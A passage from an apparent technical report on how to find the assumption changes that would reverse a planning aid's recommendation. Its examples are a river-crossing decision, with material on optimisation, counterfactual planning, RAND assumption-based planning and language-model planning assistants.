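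These results bear on whether the changed weights still fit the user's judgement, because two people out of ten got a different order of plans when they repeated the exercise. A staff could ask the commander for her weights on two occasions and compare the difference with the change needed to reverse the ranking. If her weight on speed moves from 0.5 to 0.44 overnight, a threshold of 0.444 is too close to her original weight for the ranking to be reliable.

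The trials did not test whether the flip calculation improved decisions. Participants said it would help them understand their own judgements, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Eight officers ranked the plans before and after using the aid, and only one changed the ranking.

### What counts as the smallest change

Which change counts as the smallest depends on how size is measured. Kibler and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treated all weights alike, and that a small change in a weight the user was sure of might deserve to count as much as a large change in a doubtful one. Barron and Schmidt (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models*, offered two measures, one based on squared changes and the other on entropy, which reflects how evenly the weights are spread.

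Even with three weights, the smallest change that brings the ford level can depend on how the size of a change is measured. If size is the total amount of weight moved, the smallest change moves 0.05 from speed to protection and leaves supply alone. If size is the sum of the squared changes, the smallest change alters all three weights. Neither answer is more correct, but the first is easier to explain to a commander, and the second is closer to her original weights in straight-line distance.

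Which weight is most sensitive also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose the staff changes one weight and leaves the other two as they are, without rescaling them to total 1 (which would not affect the order of the plans). Cutting speed by 0.1 removes the bridge's lead, and so does raising protection by 0.1, but the first is a 20% change and the second a 33% change. Kahraman reports a similar pattern found by the researcher Triantaphyllou. The criterion with the highest weight is usually the most sensitive when analysts measure changes as percentages, and the one with the lowest weight is usually the most sensitive when they measure them in absolute terms.

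*A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) compares 85 retired coal sites and calculates, for each of the 3,570 pairs, the smallest percentage change in each weight that would reverse the pair's order. Only 84 of those pairs include the top site. A commander needs only the comparisons with the top-ranked course of action, because a reversal between lower-ranked options, such as the 60th and 61st sites, would not affect the recommendation.

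The problem is worse when the assumptions are of different kinds. The weight on speed needs to fall by 0.056 to change the recommendation, while the estimated chance of light defences needs to fall by 0.267. These numbers can't be compared directly, because one is a change in a weight and the other a change in a probability. It is better to divide each by the largest error the staff thinks plausible. If the weight could be wrong by up to 0.03 and the chance by up to 0.4, changing the recommendation would take nearly twice the largest plausible error in the weight, but only two thirds of the largest plausible error in the chance. The staff should therefore worry first about its estimate of the enemy's defences.

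A small change can still be very unlikely. The bridge loses its lead if its speed score falls from 9 to 8.2 on a ten-point scale, but an error of that size is hard to believe if the score comes from a measured road and a drill the battalion has timed twenty times. A single patrol report could easily move the estimated chance of light defences much further.

Several flip conditions may remain even after the staff has agreed on a measure. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that having more than one explanation for a decision is not necessarily a problem. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) discards any explanation that another matches or beats on every measure of quality, then chooses among the rest according to the user's preferences. A commander may want to know about two flips of similar size, since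 he or she might respond to one by sending a scout to the bridge and to the other by discussing priorities.

*From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a smart-home system that first discards changes the user cannot make, such as a change in the weather, and then ranks the rest. This suits someone who wants to know how to get the heating to come on, but in war it would remove the most useful answers. A commander cannot choose how many troops the enemy has at the bridge, but she needs to know that the plan depends on it. Her staff should instead filter changes by plausibility and label each one that reverses the ranking as something to decide or something to watch.

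The rule for combining the scores is an assumption too. According to *PEJWAK* (Edalatpanah, 2026), which proposes a new rule, a weighted sum lets strong scores hide a severe weakness, whereas multiplying the scores makes the weakness affect the whole result. If the river staff raised each score to the power of its weight and multiplied the results, the bridge would still win with the original weights, by about 6.27 to 6.16. But the ford would overtake it once the weight on speed fell below 0.484, instead of 0.444. A speed weight of 0.47 would then change the recommendation, even with no new information about the enemy. *PEJWAK* also gives exact thresholds for its new rule, so a more complicated score does not rule out this kind of analysis.

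### Asking an optimisation program

Many planning problems have too many possible plans to list in a table. For example, a logistics staff may need to decide how many trucks to send along each of forty routes. An optimisation program can find the cheapest combination that makes every delivery. Sensitivity analysis for such programs is well established, but it has usually required an expert.

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model between the user and the optimisation program. The language model interprets the user's question and calls a tool to calculate the answer. For a "why not" question, it writes a constraint that forces the user's alternative into the plan and solves the problem again, much as Krarup and colleagues' wrapper does for search programs. In one example, when a user asks why the plan includes neither a steam boiler nor a furnace, OptiChat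 requires at least one of them and reports that the cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. "Why not" questions were the hardest for the stronger language models.

| Type of question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why not" (force an alternative) | 54.1% | 62.2% | 78.4% |
| "What if" (change an input) | 94.9% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
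| Sensitivity (effect of small changes on cost) | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The difference probably arises because the language model answers "what if" and sensitivity questions by choosing a ready-made function and filling in the details, but must write new code for "why not" questions, since a user can suggest any alternative. Most of o3's errors across all question types were logical errors, such as writing a constraint that does not represent the alternative the user meant. Such an error can produce a precise cost for the wrong plan. GPT-4.1 and o3 are now well behind the best models available, and newer ones may do better. But when Chen and colleagues removed the ready-made functions, neither model answered any sensitivity questions correctly, which is a good reason to leave the calculation to a tool.

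OptiChat has no question type for directly finding a flip condition, the point at which a different plan becomes best. A "why not" answer gives the cost of the alternative, and a sensitivity answer gives the rate at which the best cost changes near the current inputs. A user could look for the flip condition by asking a series of "what if" questions, trying a chance of 60%, then 50%, then 55%.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024), the user states which inputs may change and what kind of plan he or she wants, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change that makes such a plan optimal. The weak version requires only that the plan tie for best, while the strong version requires every optimal plan to be of the kind the user wants. At the speed weight of exactly 0.444 calculated above, the bridge and the ford tie, which satisfies the weak version, but a planner that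 breaks ties by list order would still recommend the bridge. Barron and Schmidt's method avoids this problem by letting the analyst require that the rival win by a chosen margin. For the ford to lead by 0.4, each weight has to change by twice as much as it does for a tie, giving weights of about 0.392, 0.377 and 0.231.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the approach to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a route. Its algorithms allow changes to only one constraint, so they could not find, for example, a reversal that depended on both a fuel shortage and a weak bridge.

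Near the point where a ranking reverses, the best plan can change completely while its value hardly changes. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) studies this in problems where costs and limits are weighted sums. In one example, a cost parameter moves from −7.1 to −7. The lowest value that one decision variable takes in any optimal solution drops from 3 to 0, but the best achievable cost changes by only 0.1, so a staff that watched only the cost would miss the change.

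Their remedy is to accept any plan whose cost is within a small tolerance of the best. They prove that the range of acceptable decisions then changes smoothly as costs change, however small the tolerance. Decisions can still change abruptly when the coefficients of the constraints, such as travel times, change.

The proof also assumes that plans can be blended, but a force cannot blend a bridge assault with a ford crossing. A tolerance on scores would still give staff planning the crossing some warning of a reversal. If the planner listed every plan within 0.2 points of the best, the ford would join the bridge on the list once the weight on speed fell to 0.472, before taking the lead at 0.444.

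## Changes in facts, actions and goals that lead a planner to another plan

A decision matrix can show how much a number must change before the ford scores higher than the bridge. A search program's plan also depends on things that don't vary by degree, such as whether the far bank is firm. Researchers write such a planning problem as P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of yes-or-no facts the model can express, A is the set of actions, I gives the facts' values at the start, and G is the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the force can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Changing the far bank from soft to firm is a change to I.

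### The smallest change that makes a plan possible

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) starts from a property that the user wants a plan to have. It defines a counterfactual scenario as the original planning problem with the fewest permitted changes needed to obtain that property. In the existential version, at least one valid plan must have the property. In the universal version, every valid plan must have it, and at least one valid plan must exist.

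In their food delivery example, a truck, some meat and some coffee beans are at a depot. The meat has to reach a butcher and the beans a coffee shop. The driver starts at the coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot, so no plan exists. The change in the first row of the table fixes this, and the other two rows start from the repaired problem.

| What the user wants | Version | Change | Part changed |
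|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan that makes both deliveries | At least one plan | The driver starts at the depot | Initial state |
| The truck visits the coffee shop before the butcher | At least one plan | The truck may drive from the coffee shop to the butcher | Precondition of driving |
| The truck returns to the depot afterwards | Every plan | The goal includes the truck's return | Goal |

Each change to the initial state reverses one fact. Moving the driver from the coffee shop to the depot takes two changes, one to remove the driver from the coffee shop and one to place the driver at the depot. A program that looked only for the fewest changes would make only the second, which would put the driver in both places at once. To prevent this, Gigante and colleagues let the user add plausibility constraints, which are rules that the changed problem must obey.

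Gigante and colleagues also worked out how hard these scenarios are to find. Finding an ordinary plan is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, but the time may grow exponentially. They studied both versions with changes to the initial state, the goal or the preconditions, and five of these six cases are also PSPACE-complete. The exception is changing preconditions so that every plan has the property. For that case they proved only an upper limit, the class NEXP^NP, which may be much harder, and nobody has shown whether the problem is really that hard.

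Gigante and colleagues conclude that finding a scenario is often only as hard as finding a plan. The two problems are then in the same complexity class, but a user could still wait far longer for a scenario. Their proof for the initial state has the computer try every altered starting point within the permitted number of changes, reusing the same memory each time. With 30 doubtful facts and up to three changes, the computer would have 4,525 planning problems to solve, which would take about three days at a minute each. They have not yet built a program, and leave efficient algorithms to future work.

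### Possible plans and preferred plans

Counterfactual scenarios are about which plans are possible, but a commander usually wants to know which plan is preferred. In the search program's version of the river crossing, the bridge plan takes four hours and the ford plan takes six. If the commander asks for the smallest change that would allow a plan to use the ford, the answer is that none is needed, because the six-hour plan is already valid.

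The universal version produces a flip condition, since a planner must recommend the ford if every valid plan uses it. But this condition is too strict, because it requires the bridge to become unusable. A firm bank would cut the ford plan to three hours and change the recommendation even if the bridge were still usable. She could get closer by asking for a plan that uses the ford and takes less than four hours. The complexity results cover only yes-or-no facts, but a staff could use a few of these to represent a short mission clock.

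*Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that removes details from the problem until the recommended plan and the foil are as close in cost as possible. A later paper, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks why a planner used truck 1 instead of truck 2. If the two plans cost the same once the program ignores a bridge's weight limit, the limit explains the difference. The team also asked 20 people to explain such differences and found that they too pointed to details whose removal would close the gap.

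The 2026 paper measures how much of the gap each removal closes and how much it improves the best plan for the original problem. If the program ignores the soft bank, the best plan overall and the best plan using the ford become the same three-hour plan, so the whole two-hour gap closes. The best achievable time also falls from four hours to three, an improvement of 25%.

Krarup and colleagues consider removing an obstacle most suitable for explanation if it closes the gap between the two plans' times and leaves the best time unchanged. Someone who wants to know what would make the ford the better choice needs a removal that lowers the best time. If the best time is still four hours, the bridge plan still achieves it and the ford plan only matches it. The method also only removes obstacles, so it cannot show that a stronger enemy at the bridge would favour the ford.

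### Changing costs until the foil wins

An ordinary optimisation program finds the best plan for a given set of costs. Inverse optimisation starts with a plan and finds the smallest change in costs that would make it the best. For example, if a convoy can reach its objective in 10 hours by the bridge or 12 by the ford, inverse optimisation can find the smallest change in those travel times that would make the ford the better route.

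| Leg | By the bridge (hours) | By the ford (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Road to the river | 6 | 5 |
| Crossing | 1 | 4 |
| Shared road to the objective | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **12** |

The program minimises the total change in leg times, Σ|w′ⱼ − wⱼ|, where w lists the current times and w′ the changed ones, while requiring that no route be shorter than the ford route under w′. The smallest change here is two hours, which makes the ford and bridge routes tie. It could be two hours off the ford crossing, two hours added to the road to the bridge, or one hour of each. Changing the time on the shared road would not help, because it affects both routes equally.

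The foil has to beat every other plan, not only the recommended one. Suppose there is also a ferry route that takes 11 hours and shares no legs with the others. Adding two hours to the bridge road would now make the ferry the best choice. The smallest change is still two hours in total, but at least one of those hours must be taken off the ford route.

The calculation is simpler if only the foil's own cost may change. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, proved that for plans of yes-or-no choices, a program needs to solve the problem only twice, once freely and once with the foil forced in. The required change is the difference between the two results. For the convoy, this is 12 − 10 = 2 hours, so the ford crossing would have to take two hours instead of four. Changes to other quantities, such as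 appointment dates, have to be found through repeated runs that each halve the range. In the paper's example, a patient with an appointment in three months learns that an urgency score of 5 instead of 3 would have moved it to next month.

In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) built and tested a system for routes on foot or by robot. Its map divides a university campus into small areas of easy or hard terrain, and each metre of hard terrain counts as eight metres of easy terrain. A user draws the path they expected, and the system finds the smallest number of areas that would have to change terrain type for that path to be best.

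Their faster method builds the list of rival paths gradually. It first finds changes that make the user's path beat the current best one. It then looks for any other path that is now shorter than the user's, adds it to the list, and repeats until none remains. The table compares this method with solving the whole problem at once and with a general search of the kind used for model reconciliation.

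| Areas changed | Gradual method | Whole problem at once | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 77 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 14 | 0.5 seconds | 82 seconds | 49 minutes |
| 37 | 1.6 seconds | 84 seconds | over an hour |

The question that needed 37 changes could be answered by 22 different sets of that size. To find out whether users benefit from seeing every set, Brandão and colleagues asked 19 people with experience of planning algorithms to guess which of two paths was faster, then showed them the answer and an explanation before the next question. The median score was 80% correct for people who saw one set of changes each time. It was about 65% both for those who saw only the two travel times and for those who saw every smallest set. The researchers suspect that the long lists, with up to 27 sets, overwhelmed people. Only 12 or 13 people saw each kind of explanation,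 so the difference is uncertain.

### Which kinds of change researchers have studied

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys research on changing the planning problem itself and groups that research by which part of the problem changes.

| Part changed | River example | Main purposes in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model can express | A second engineer company exists | Rarely changed; recent work lets a plan create or remove objects |
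| Actions | Trucks may cross a damaged bridge | Make an impossible task possible, make a given plan the best, or restrict what others can do |
| Initial state | The far bank is firm | Make an impossible task possible, or allow a better plan |
| Goal | Cross with half the force | Choose among goals, or adjust them during the operation |

The work on better plans is close to what a staff needs. Before an operation starts, the program identifies facts that would allow a better plan if they changed, then monitors them. A firm far bank would go on that list. But the list would leave out changes that only make the current plan worse, and a commander needs to watch for those too.

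Pozanco and colleagues found very few systems that combine even two kinds of change, and none that creates a new action rather than altering or removing an existing one. A planner with no action for building a pontoon bridge would therefore never report that building one could change its recommendation.

### Who decides which changes are permitted

In all these methods, someone must specify what may change, and that choice can determine the answer. Korikov and colleagues allow changes only to the questioner's own characteristics, partly to protect other people's privacy. This makes sense for a patient asking about an appointment. In the convoy example, the same rule would allow the explanation that a faster ford crossing changes the route, but exclude the explanation that a two-hour delay on the bridge road does too.

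Without such a rule, the answer may not include the option in question. In a problem from *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, a program must choose the cheapest set of items that meets a demand. The smallest change that brings one rejected item into the solution alters two other items and leaves the rejected one as it was. A commander who asks "why not the ford?" might receive an answer entirely about the bridge. That answer would still be a true flip condition, and perhaps the one she most needs.

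Gigante and colleagues exclude changes to the effects of actions because they want to avoid implausible answers, such as vehicles that use no fuel, and trivial ones, such as a first action that achieves the whole goal. Their framework could include effects, and probably should for military plans. The river plan assumes that shelling the far bank will have the effect of suppressing the defenders, which is one of its more doubtful assumptions.

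Limits on the size of changes can also rule out an answer. In the integer study, each number could change by at most 5%, and 250 of the 960 test questions had no answer within that limit. "No change found" therefore means only that the program found none among the changes it was allowed to make. The intelligence officer and the engineers know which facts are in doubt, so they can write the list of permitted changes better than a software vendor can. The planner should show that list with every answer.

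### Facts that matter only together

If the river has a strong current and a soft bank, the ford plan takes eight hours. A gentle current alone saves two hours, but neither that nor a firm bank alone makes the ford plan faster than the bridge. Both changes together cut the ford plan to three hours and change the recommendation.

Inverse optimisation can find such combinations. *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) applied it to a map of central London with live traffic data. When a user asked why a more direct route was not the fastest, the system replied that Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way. Reopening Endell Street alone would not have made the direct route the fastest.

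Finding the smallest combination can take a long time. The integer study used problems with only 10 to 40 items and allowed ten hours for each question, but 42 questions remained unsettled.

Counting changes can also make a combination of changes look less likely than it is. One dry month might both firm up the bank and weaken the current, but a program would count these as two changes.

### An opponent who reacts

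The methods above change some assumptions and hold everything else fixed, including what the enemy does. But suppose a patrol finds that the far bank of the ford is firm, and the crossing times depend on where the enemy puts its guns. An enemy who learns that the force is heading for the ford may move there.

| | Guns at the bridge | Guns at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Force uses the bridge | 4 hours | 3 hours |
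| Force uses the ford | 3 hours | 5 hours |

If the guns stay at the bridge, a firm bank changes the recommendation to the ford. If the enemy can see which way the force is going and move the guns in time, the ford takes five hours and the bridge four, so the planner should still recommend the bridge. The recommendation therefore changes only if the bank is firm and the enemy is too slow to respond.

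If each side must choose without seeing the other's choice, neither crossing is always best. The standard game theory solution is for the force to choose at random, taking the bridge two times in three, for an expected time of about 3.7 hours whatever the enemy does. With a soft bank, the ford would take at least six hours, and the force should always use the bridge. The firm bank therefore changes how often the force should use the bridge, which a planner that can report only a single best plan cannot express.

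A reacting enemy also adds to the computation. The integer study's proof that flip conditions are hard to find uses a contest in which one player removes a limited number of items and the other chooses the best of what remains. So a program may have to solve the planner's problem again for every candidate change even without an enemy, and if the enemy can react, the program must also work out the enemy's best reply to each plan.

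An enemy could use the same calculation against the force. Alsheeb and Brandão note that it resembles network attacks that remove as few links as possible to make a chosen path the best. One of their London answers included the fact that the Strand was open, because closing it would help push the fastest route through the point the user had picked. An enemy who wanted the convoy at the ford could look for the easiest set of roads to block that would send it there, so a staff should guard its list of changes that would alter the plan as closely as the plan itself.

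### Tests on military problems

No published study appears to have tested these methods on a military planning problem, although the US Army tried the equivalent calculation for weights in 1978. The US Air Force's research office funded Brandão and colleagues, but they used a map of a campus. *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* (Korikov and Beck, 2021) used standard problems of selecting items and scheduling jobs on a machine.

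*Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024) may be the closest work to a military setting. It uses inverse optimisation to explain the routes of off-road vehicles, and reports favourable results from a short user study. Its explanations cover slopes, obstacles and what the vehicle can do. They would help a staff judge the far bank at the ford, but not the enemy's response.

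## Assumptions the planner does not represent

All the methods described so far change something the planner's model already contains. Suppose the far bank of the river belongs to an allied country. Its government has agreed to a crossing at the ford, but the bridge carries the country's main railway, and nobody has asked whether the force may fight there. The decision matrix has no entry for permission, so even a correct list of every flip condition in it wouldn't show the commander that a refusal would rule out the recommended plan.

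Leaving the ally's consent out of the model has the same effect as setting its probability to 100%, although no officer decided that consent was certain.

### Load-bearing assumptions

While helping the US Army with long-range planning at the end of the Cold War, RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding such gaps. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps.

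| Step | River example |
|---|---|
| Find the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan | The ally will allow an assault on the bridge |
| Pick out those that could plausibly fail in the period the plan covers | The ally holds an election before the crossing |
| Define signposts, events that show an assumption becoming more or less secure | The leading candidate promises to keep foreign troops off the railway |
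| Define shaping actions, which help the assumption hold | Offer to repair any damage to the railway |
| Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure | Move engineers and matting close to the ford |

Dewar, in a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the assumptions in the first row load-bearing. Many assumptions are not load-bearing. For example, the Army's plans in 1990 assumed that it would fight alongside other nations, but Dewar and colleagues judged that fighting alone would not have changed those plans. The plans also assumed that American long-range weapons would work well, and would have been in serious trouble if the weapons had not.

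Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues advise starting from a choice in the plan and asking what would have to be true for that choice to be right. "Seize the bridge" is a good place to start because it is right only if the bridge can bear the trucks, the enemy has not mined it and the ally consents. "We will train excellent soldiers" reveals little because it would be right in any circumstances.

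Researchers found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They printed nine as examples, and only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important by their definition. This is the researchers' own judgement of one document, but it suggests that a planner's list of stated assumptions may leave out the most important ones.

Some assumptions are hard to spot because planning staff have recorded them as facts. US joint doctrine, as Marshall (2011) quotes it in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, counted verified enemy positions as facts. Dewar and colleagues treat a report that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks as an assumption, even though it looks like a fact, because the figure came from indirect measurement. A program that varies only the entries labelled "assumption" will never test assumptions recorded as facts.

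To find out which assumptions could fail, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them Army officers, to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and guess what the Army now did. The participants could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant. A river staff could try a shorter version by asking an officer from another unit what he or she would want to know after a week out of contact. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may even be better than insiders at judging which assumptions could fail, although people who know the plan have to identify the assumptions first.

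A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The second requirement is particularly difficult to meet in war, because an enemy who knows what the scouts are watching for can stage it.

The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented, and offers cases instead. In late 2000, a manufacturing company learned through the method that its plans assumed the boom would continue. The downturn came before the company had fully considered that possibility, so it was less surprised than it might have been but not entirely prepared.

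### What intelligence analysts have to disclose

US intelligence agencies have made part of this practice a rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set it out in the directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). Under the current, amended version, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain "the implications for judgments if assumptions prove to be incorrect" and, where appropriate, "identify indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments", which are the same as signposts.

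This is close to a requirement to report flip conditions and goes further than the Army's briefing format, which requires only the assumptions used. But it applies to judgements about the world, not to plans. An analyst who reports that the enemy holds the bridge lightly has to explain what would change that estimate. To decide whether the force should use the ford if that estimate changes, the staff have to connect the analyst's indicators to their own comparison of the plans.

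The rule also depends on analysts noticing their assumptions. An analyst who has never considered whether the ally will consent cannot explain what happens if it refuses.

### Searching thousands of cases

A staff that has listed its doubtful assumptions still has to find out which combinations of them matter. Robust decision making, another RAND method, does this by starting with a plan, using a model to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and looking for what the failures have in common. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backward, because the usual approach predicts the future first and then picks the best plan for it. The search for what the failures share is called scenario discovery, which *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant)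 defines as using algorithms to identify the plausible future conditions that may lead to unacceptable results.

Suppose the river staff runs its matrix 10,000 times, each time drawing two values uniformly at random: a weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6, and a chance from 40% to 100% that the enemy holds the bridge lightly. The ford wins in about 32% of the runs. An algorithm then looks for a "box", a set of simple limits that includes many of the runs the ford wins and few of the others. PRIM, a common algorithm for this, starts with a box containing all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one edge, so that the ford wins a growing share of the runs that remain.

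Analysts judge a box by its density (the share of runs inside it that the ford wins) and its coverage (the share of all the ford's wins that fall inside it).

| Box in which the ford tends to win | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed below 0.47 and chance below 68% | 100% | 51% |
| Weight on speed below 0.50 and chance below 70% | 91% | 71% |

Every case in the first box is one in which the commander should switch, but the box leaves out half of those cases. The second box includes more of them, along with some in which she should not. A box also has to be simple enough to use. In a worked example from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box in that example contains 45 runs, all of them among the 89, but defining it requires limits on six factors. A commander can keep two limits in mind during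 an operation, but probably not six.

In one of RAND's published cases, the result depended on an assumption that other analysts had not varied. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress passed a law under which the government would share very large losses. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the law, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money or save it. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost money. Their analysis could not represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do, so they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

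RAND's analysts couldn't predict what future Congresses would do either, so they let the compensation range from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that best predicted whether the law saved money were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Renewal saved money over a wide range of both. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any assumption about compensation other than zero would have reversed the official conclusion.

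Congress renewed the law. RAND itself says the analysis helped, but the reversal doesn't depend on how much influence the analysis had. The two agencies had in effect set to zero a factor their analysis could not vary, much as the river staff set the ally's consent to 100%. Thousands of runs would not have exposed the error unless someone had added compensation to the factors being varied.

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions the United States should buy, and RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* recommends it for designing future forces. Such decisions allow far more time for analysis than a river crossing does, but a decision matrix takes almost no time to run. The main difficulty for a staff planning a crossing would be deciding what to put in the matrix.

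### Asking a language model what is missing

A language model can draw on far more than the entries in a matrix, so it might suggest the ally's consent as an assumption without being told about it. Critiquing someone else's plan in this way is different from knowing what would change its own recommendation.

The most detailed military account is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026). Christopher Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where staff used language models while planning a reorganisation of the command. He reports that the models repeatedly produced neat descriptions of the command's roles and missions. Each description failed at a different point, usually because it made one role subordinate to another. The planners compared these failures and concluded that no single description could work. They recommended that the commander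 accept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

The hidden assumption was that the command had one overriding purpose. By Denzel's account, no model identified it. People inferred it from several failed attempts, which the models had made easy to produce. Denzel also warns of the opposite result, in which a staff treats the first tidy plan as finished and never notices the choice hidden in it. This is one participant's experience, with no comparison group, and the planners were trying to frame a mission, not list assumptions. Still, it suggests that a river staff could ask for five different justifications of the bridge and look for assumptions common to all five.

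Experiments outside the military show that models often leave assumptions unstated unless prompted. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk. In one task, child-welfare workers want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes. The records include children who received help, so a program trained on all of them will tend to rate children as safe when it was the help that protected them. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened.

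When the prompt did not mention the problem, none of the 349 child-welfare and healthcare programs from the six older models dealt with it. The five newer models dealt with it in 2% of healthcare programs, 23% of child-welfare programs and 78% of job-training programs. The last rate may be higher because researchers have written about the job-training dataset for decades. A short description of how interventions affect outcomes raised the newer models' success to 448 out of 450 across the three tasks.

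The remedy assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the child's risk. When Zhang and Coston told the models to use the remedy, only 2.4% of the older models' suitable responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption behind it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses. The prompts did not ask for assumptions, so these figures measure how often the models volunteer them, not whether they could list them if asked. For a staff, the lesson is to ask for assumptions directly and to describe the setting. Telling the planner that the far bank belongs to an ally may help more than asking it to think of everything.

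A model can also mention a problem without acting on it. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses to the prompt without hints, the explanation acknowledged that interventions affect the records, but the program did not account for this effect. Most of these responses warned the user about the limitation. A planner could similarly write a paragraph about the ally's consent and then rank the plans as if consent were certain.

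Models seem able to suggest possibilities worth checking. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 988 sets of inconclusive evidence, including accident investigations and computer failures, and asked for explanations to pursue. A language model then compared the answers with each other and with hypotheses extracted from experts' reports. Three models ranked above the experts' hypotheses overall, but only one did so on safety investigations, arguably the closest of the six subjects to military work. The comparison assessed whether answers were well grounded, varied and useful, but did not assess which explanation was true. Structured analytic techniques had mixed effects that varied by model, so a checklist does not reliably improve the suggestions.

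A language model can also add hidden assumptions when it builds the planner. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of software written by language models and found between two and five unstated design choices in every task, with an average of 3.8. Its remedy is to have the model list these choices along with the code, so that a developer can revise them. If a language model turns a written order into a decision matrix, the staff should ask it for the same kind of list.

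### Long lists and how to shorten them

A model will keep listing assumptions for as long as someone asks, but a commander with two hours to decide cannot use 200 unranked ones. Dewar and colleagues had the same problem with human planners and wrote that "2,000 is clearly too many". They suggest ranking assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. But they advise against cutting the list early, because Cold War planners would probably have removed the possibility that the threat to Europe might disappear.

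The best reply to the objection is that the staff can add each item to the model and test it. They can set many items aside immediately because problems such as bad radios would hamper all three crossings equally.

The ally's consent can change which plan ranks first. Suppose a late refusal would force the troops to march to the ford after losing a day, and the staff scores that outcome at 3. The bridge plan is then worth 6.7 if the ally agrees and 3 if it refuses, so the ford plan scores higher once the chance of consent falls below about 89%. The estimate of the enemy's strength would have to change more to reverse the recommendation, falling from 80% to 53%. The staff therefore has good reason to call the ally, even though the matrix left out its consent.

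Software can do some of this work. *YUKTI* (2026) presents a system that turns a written description of a situation into a model with uncertain quantities, repeatedly draws new values for them, and reports how often each option remains feasible and unbeaten on every objective at once. Such a system could sort a long list quickly, once someone has put the items into the description.

Testing has limits, however. The 89% threshold depends on the score of 3, which the staff made up, and would fall to about 76% with a score of 5. Testing items one at a time can also miss combinations, like the soft bank and strong current at the ford. Lempert and colleagues describe a water plan for part of Southern California that missed its cost goal in 120 of 200 simulated cases. Three of six uncertain factors accounted for the high costs, but only in combination: less rain, less of that rain reaching the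 aquifers, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water.

The same study gives some support for using signposts. When the analysts kept the plan's early actions but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and respond to any large gap, the number of high-cost cases fell to about 30. These results are simulated, but they suggest that a staff doesn't have to settle every doubtful assumption before it acts if it watches the right ones and can still change course.

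No test can show that a list of assumptions is complete. A good record on earlier missions is little evidence that it is, because the next mission may involve a different ally or none. Pfaff (2026) makes the related point in *Fighting with Data* that past reliability is least helpful for judging AI-generated courses of action, since operators cannot know in advance whether one will work.

A comparison of crossings also leaves out some assumptions, such as the need to cross the river this week. No score for the bridge or the ford will show whether the force needs to cross then, so the staff can only ask the commander.

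## Whether language models can say what would change their recommendation

Officers can change a single entry in a decision matrix or a search program's model, but with a language model they can usually change only the text of the brief. Even if the language model prints a table of scores beside its recommendation, the recommendation may not have come from the table.

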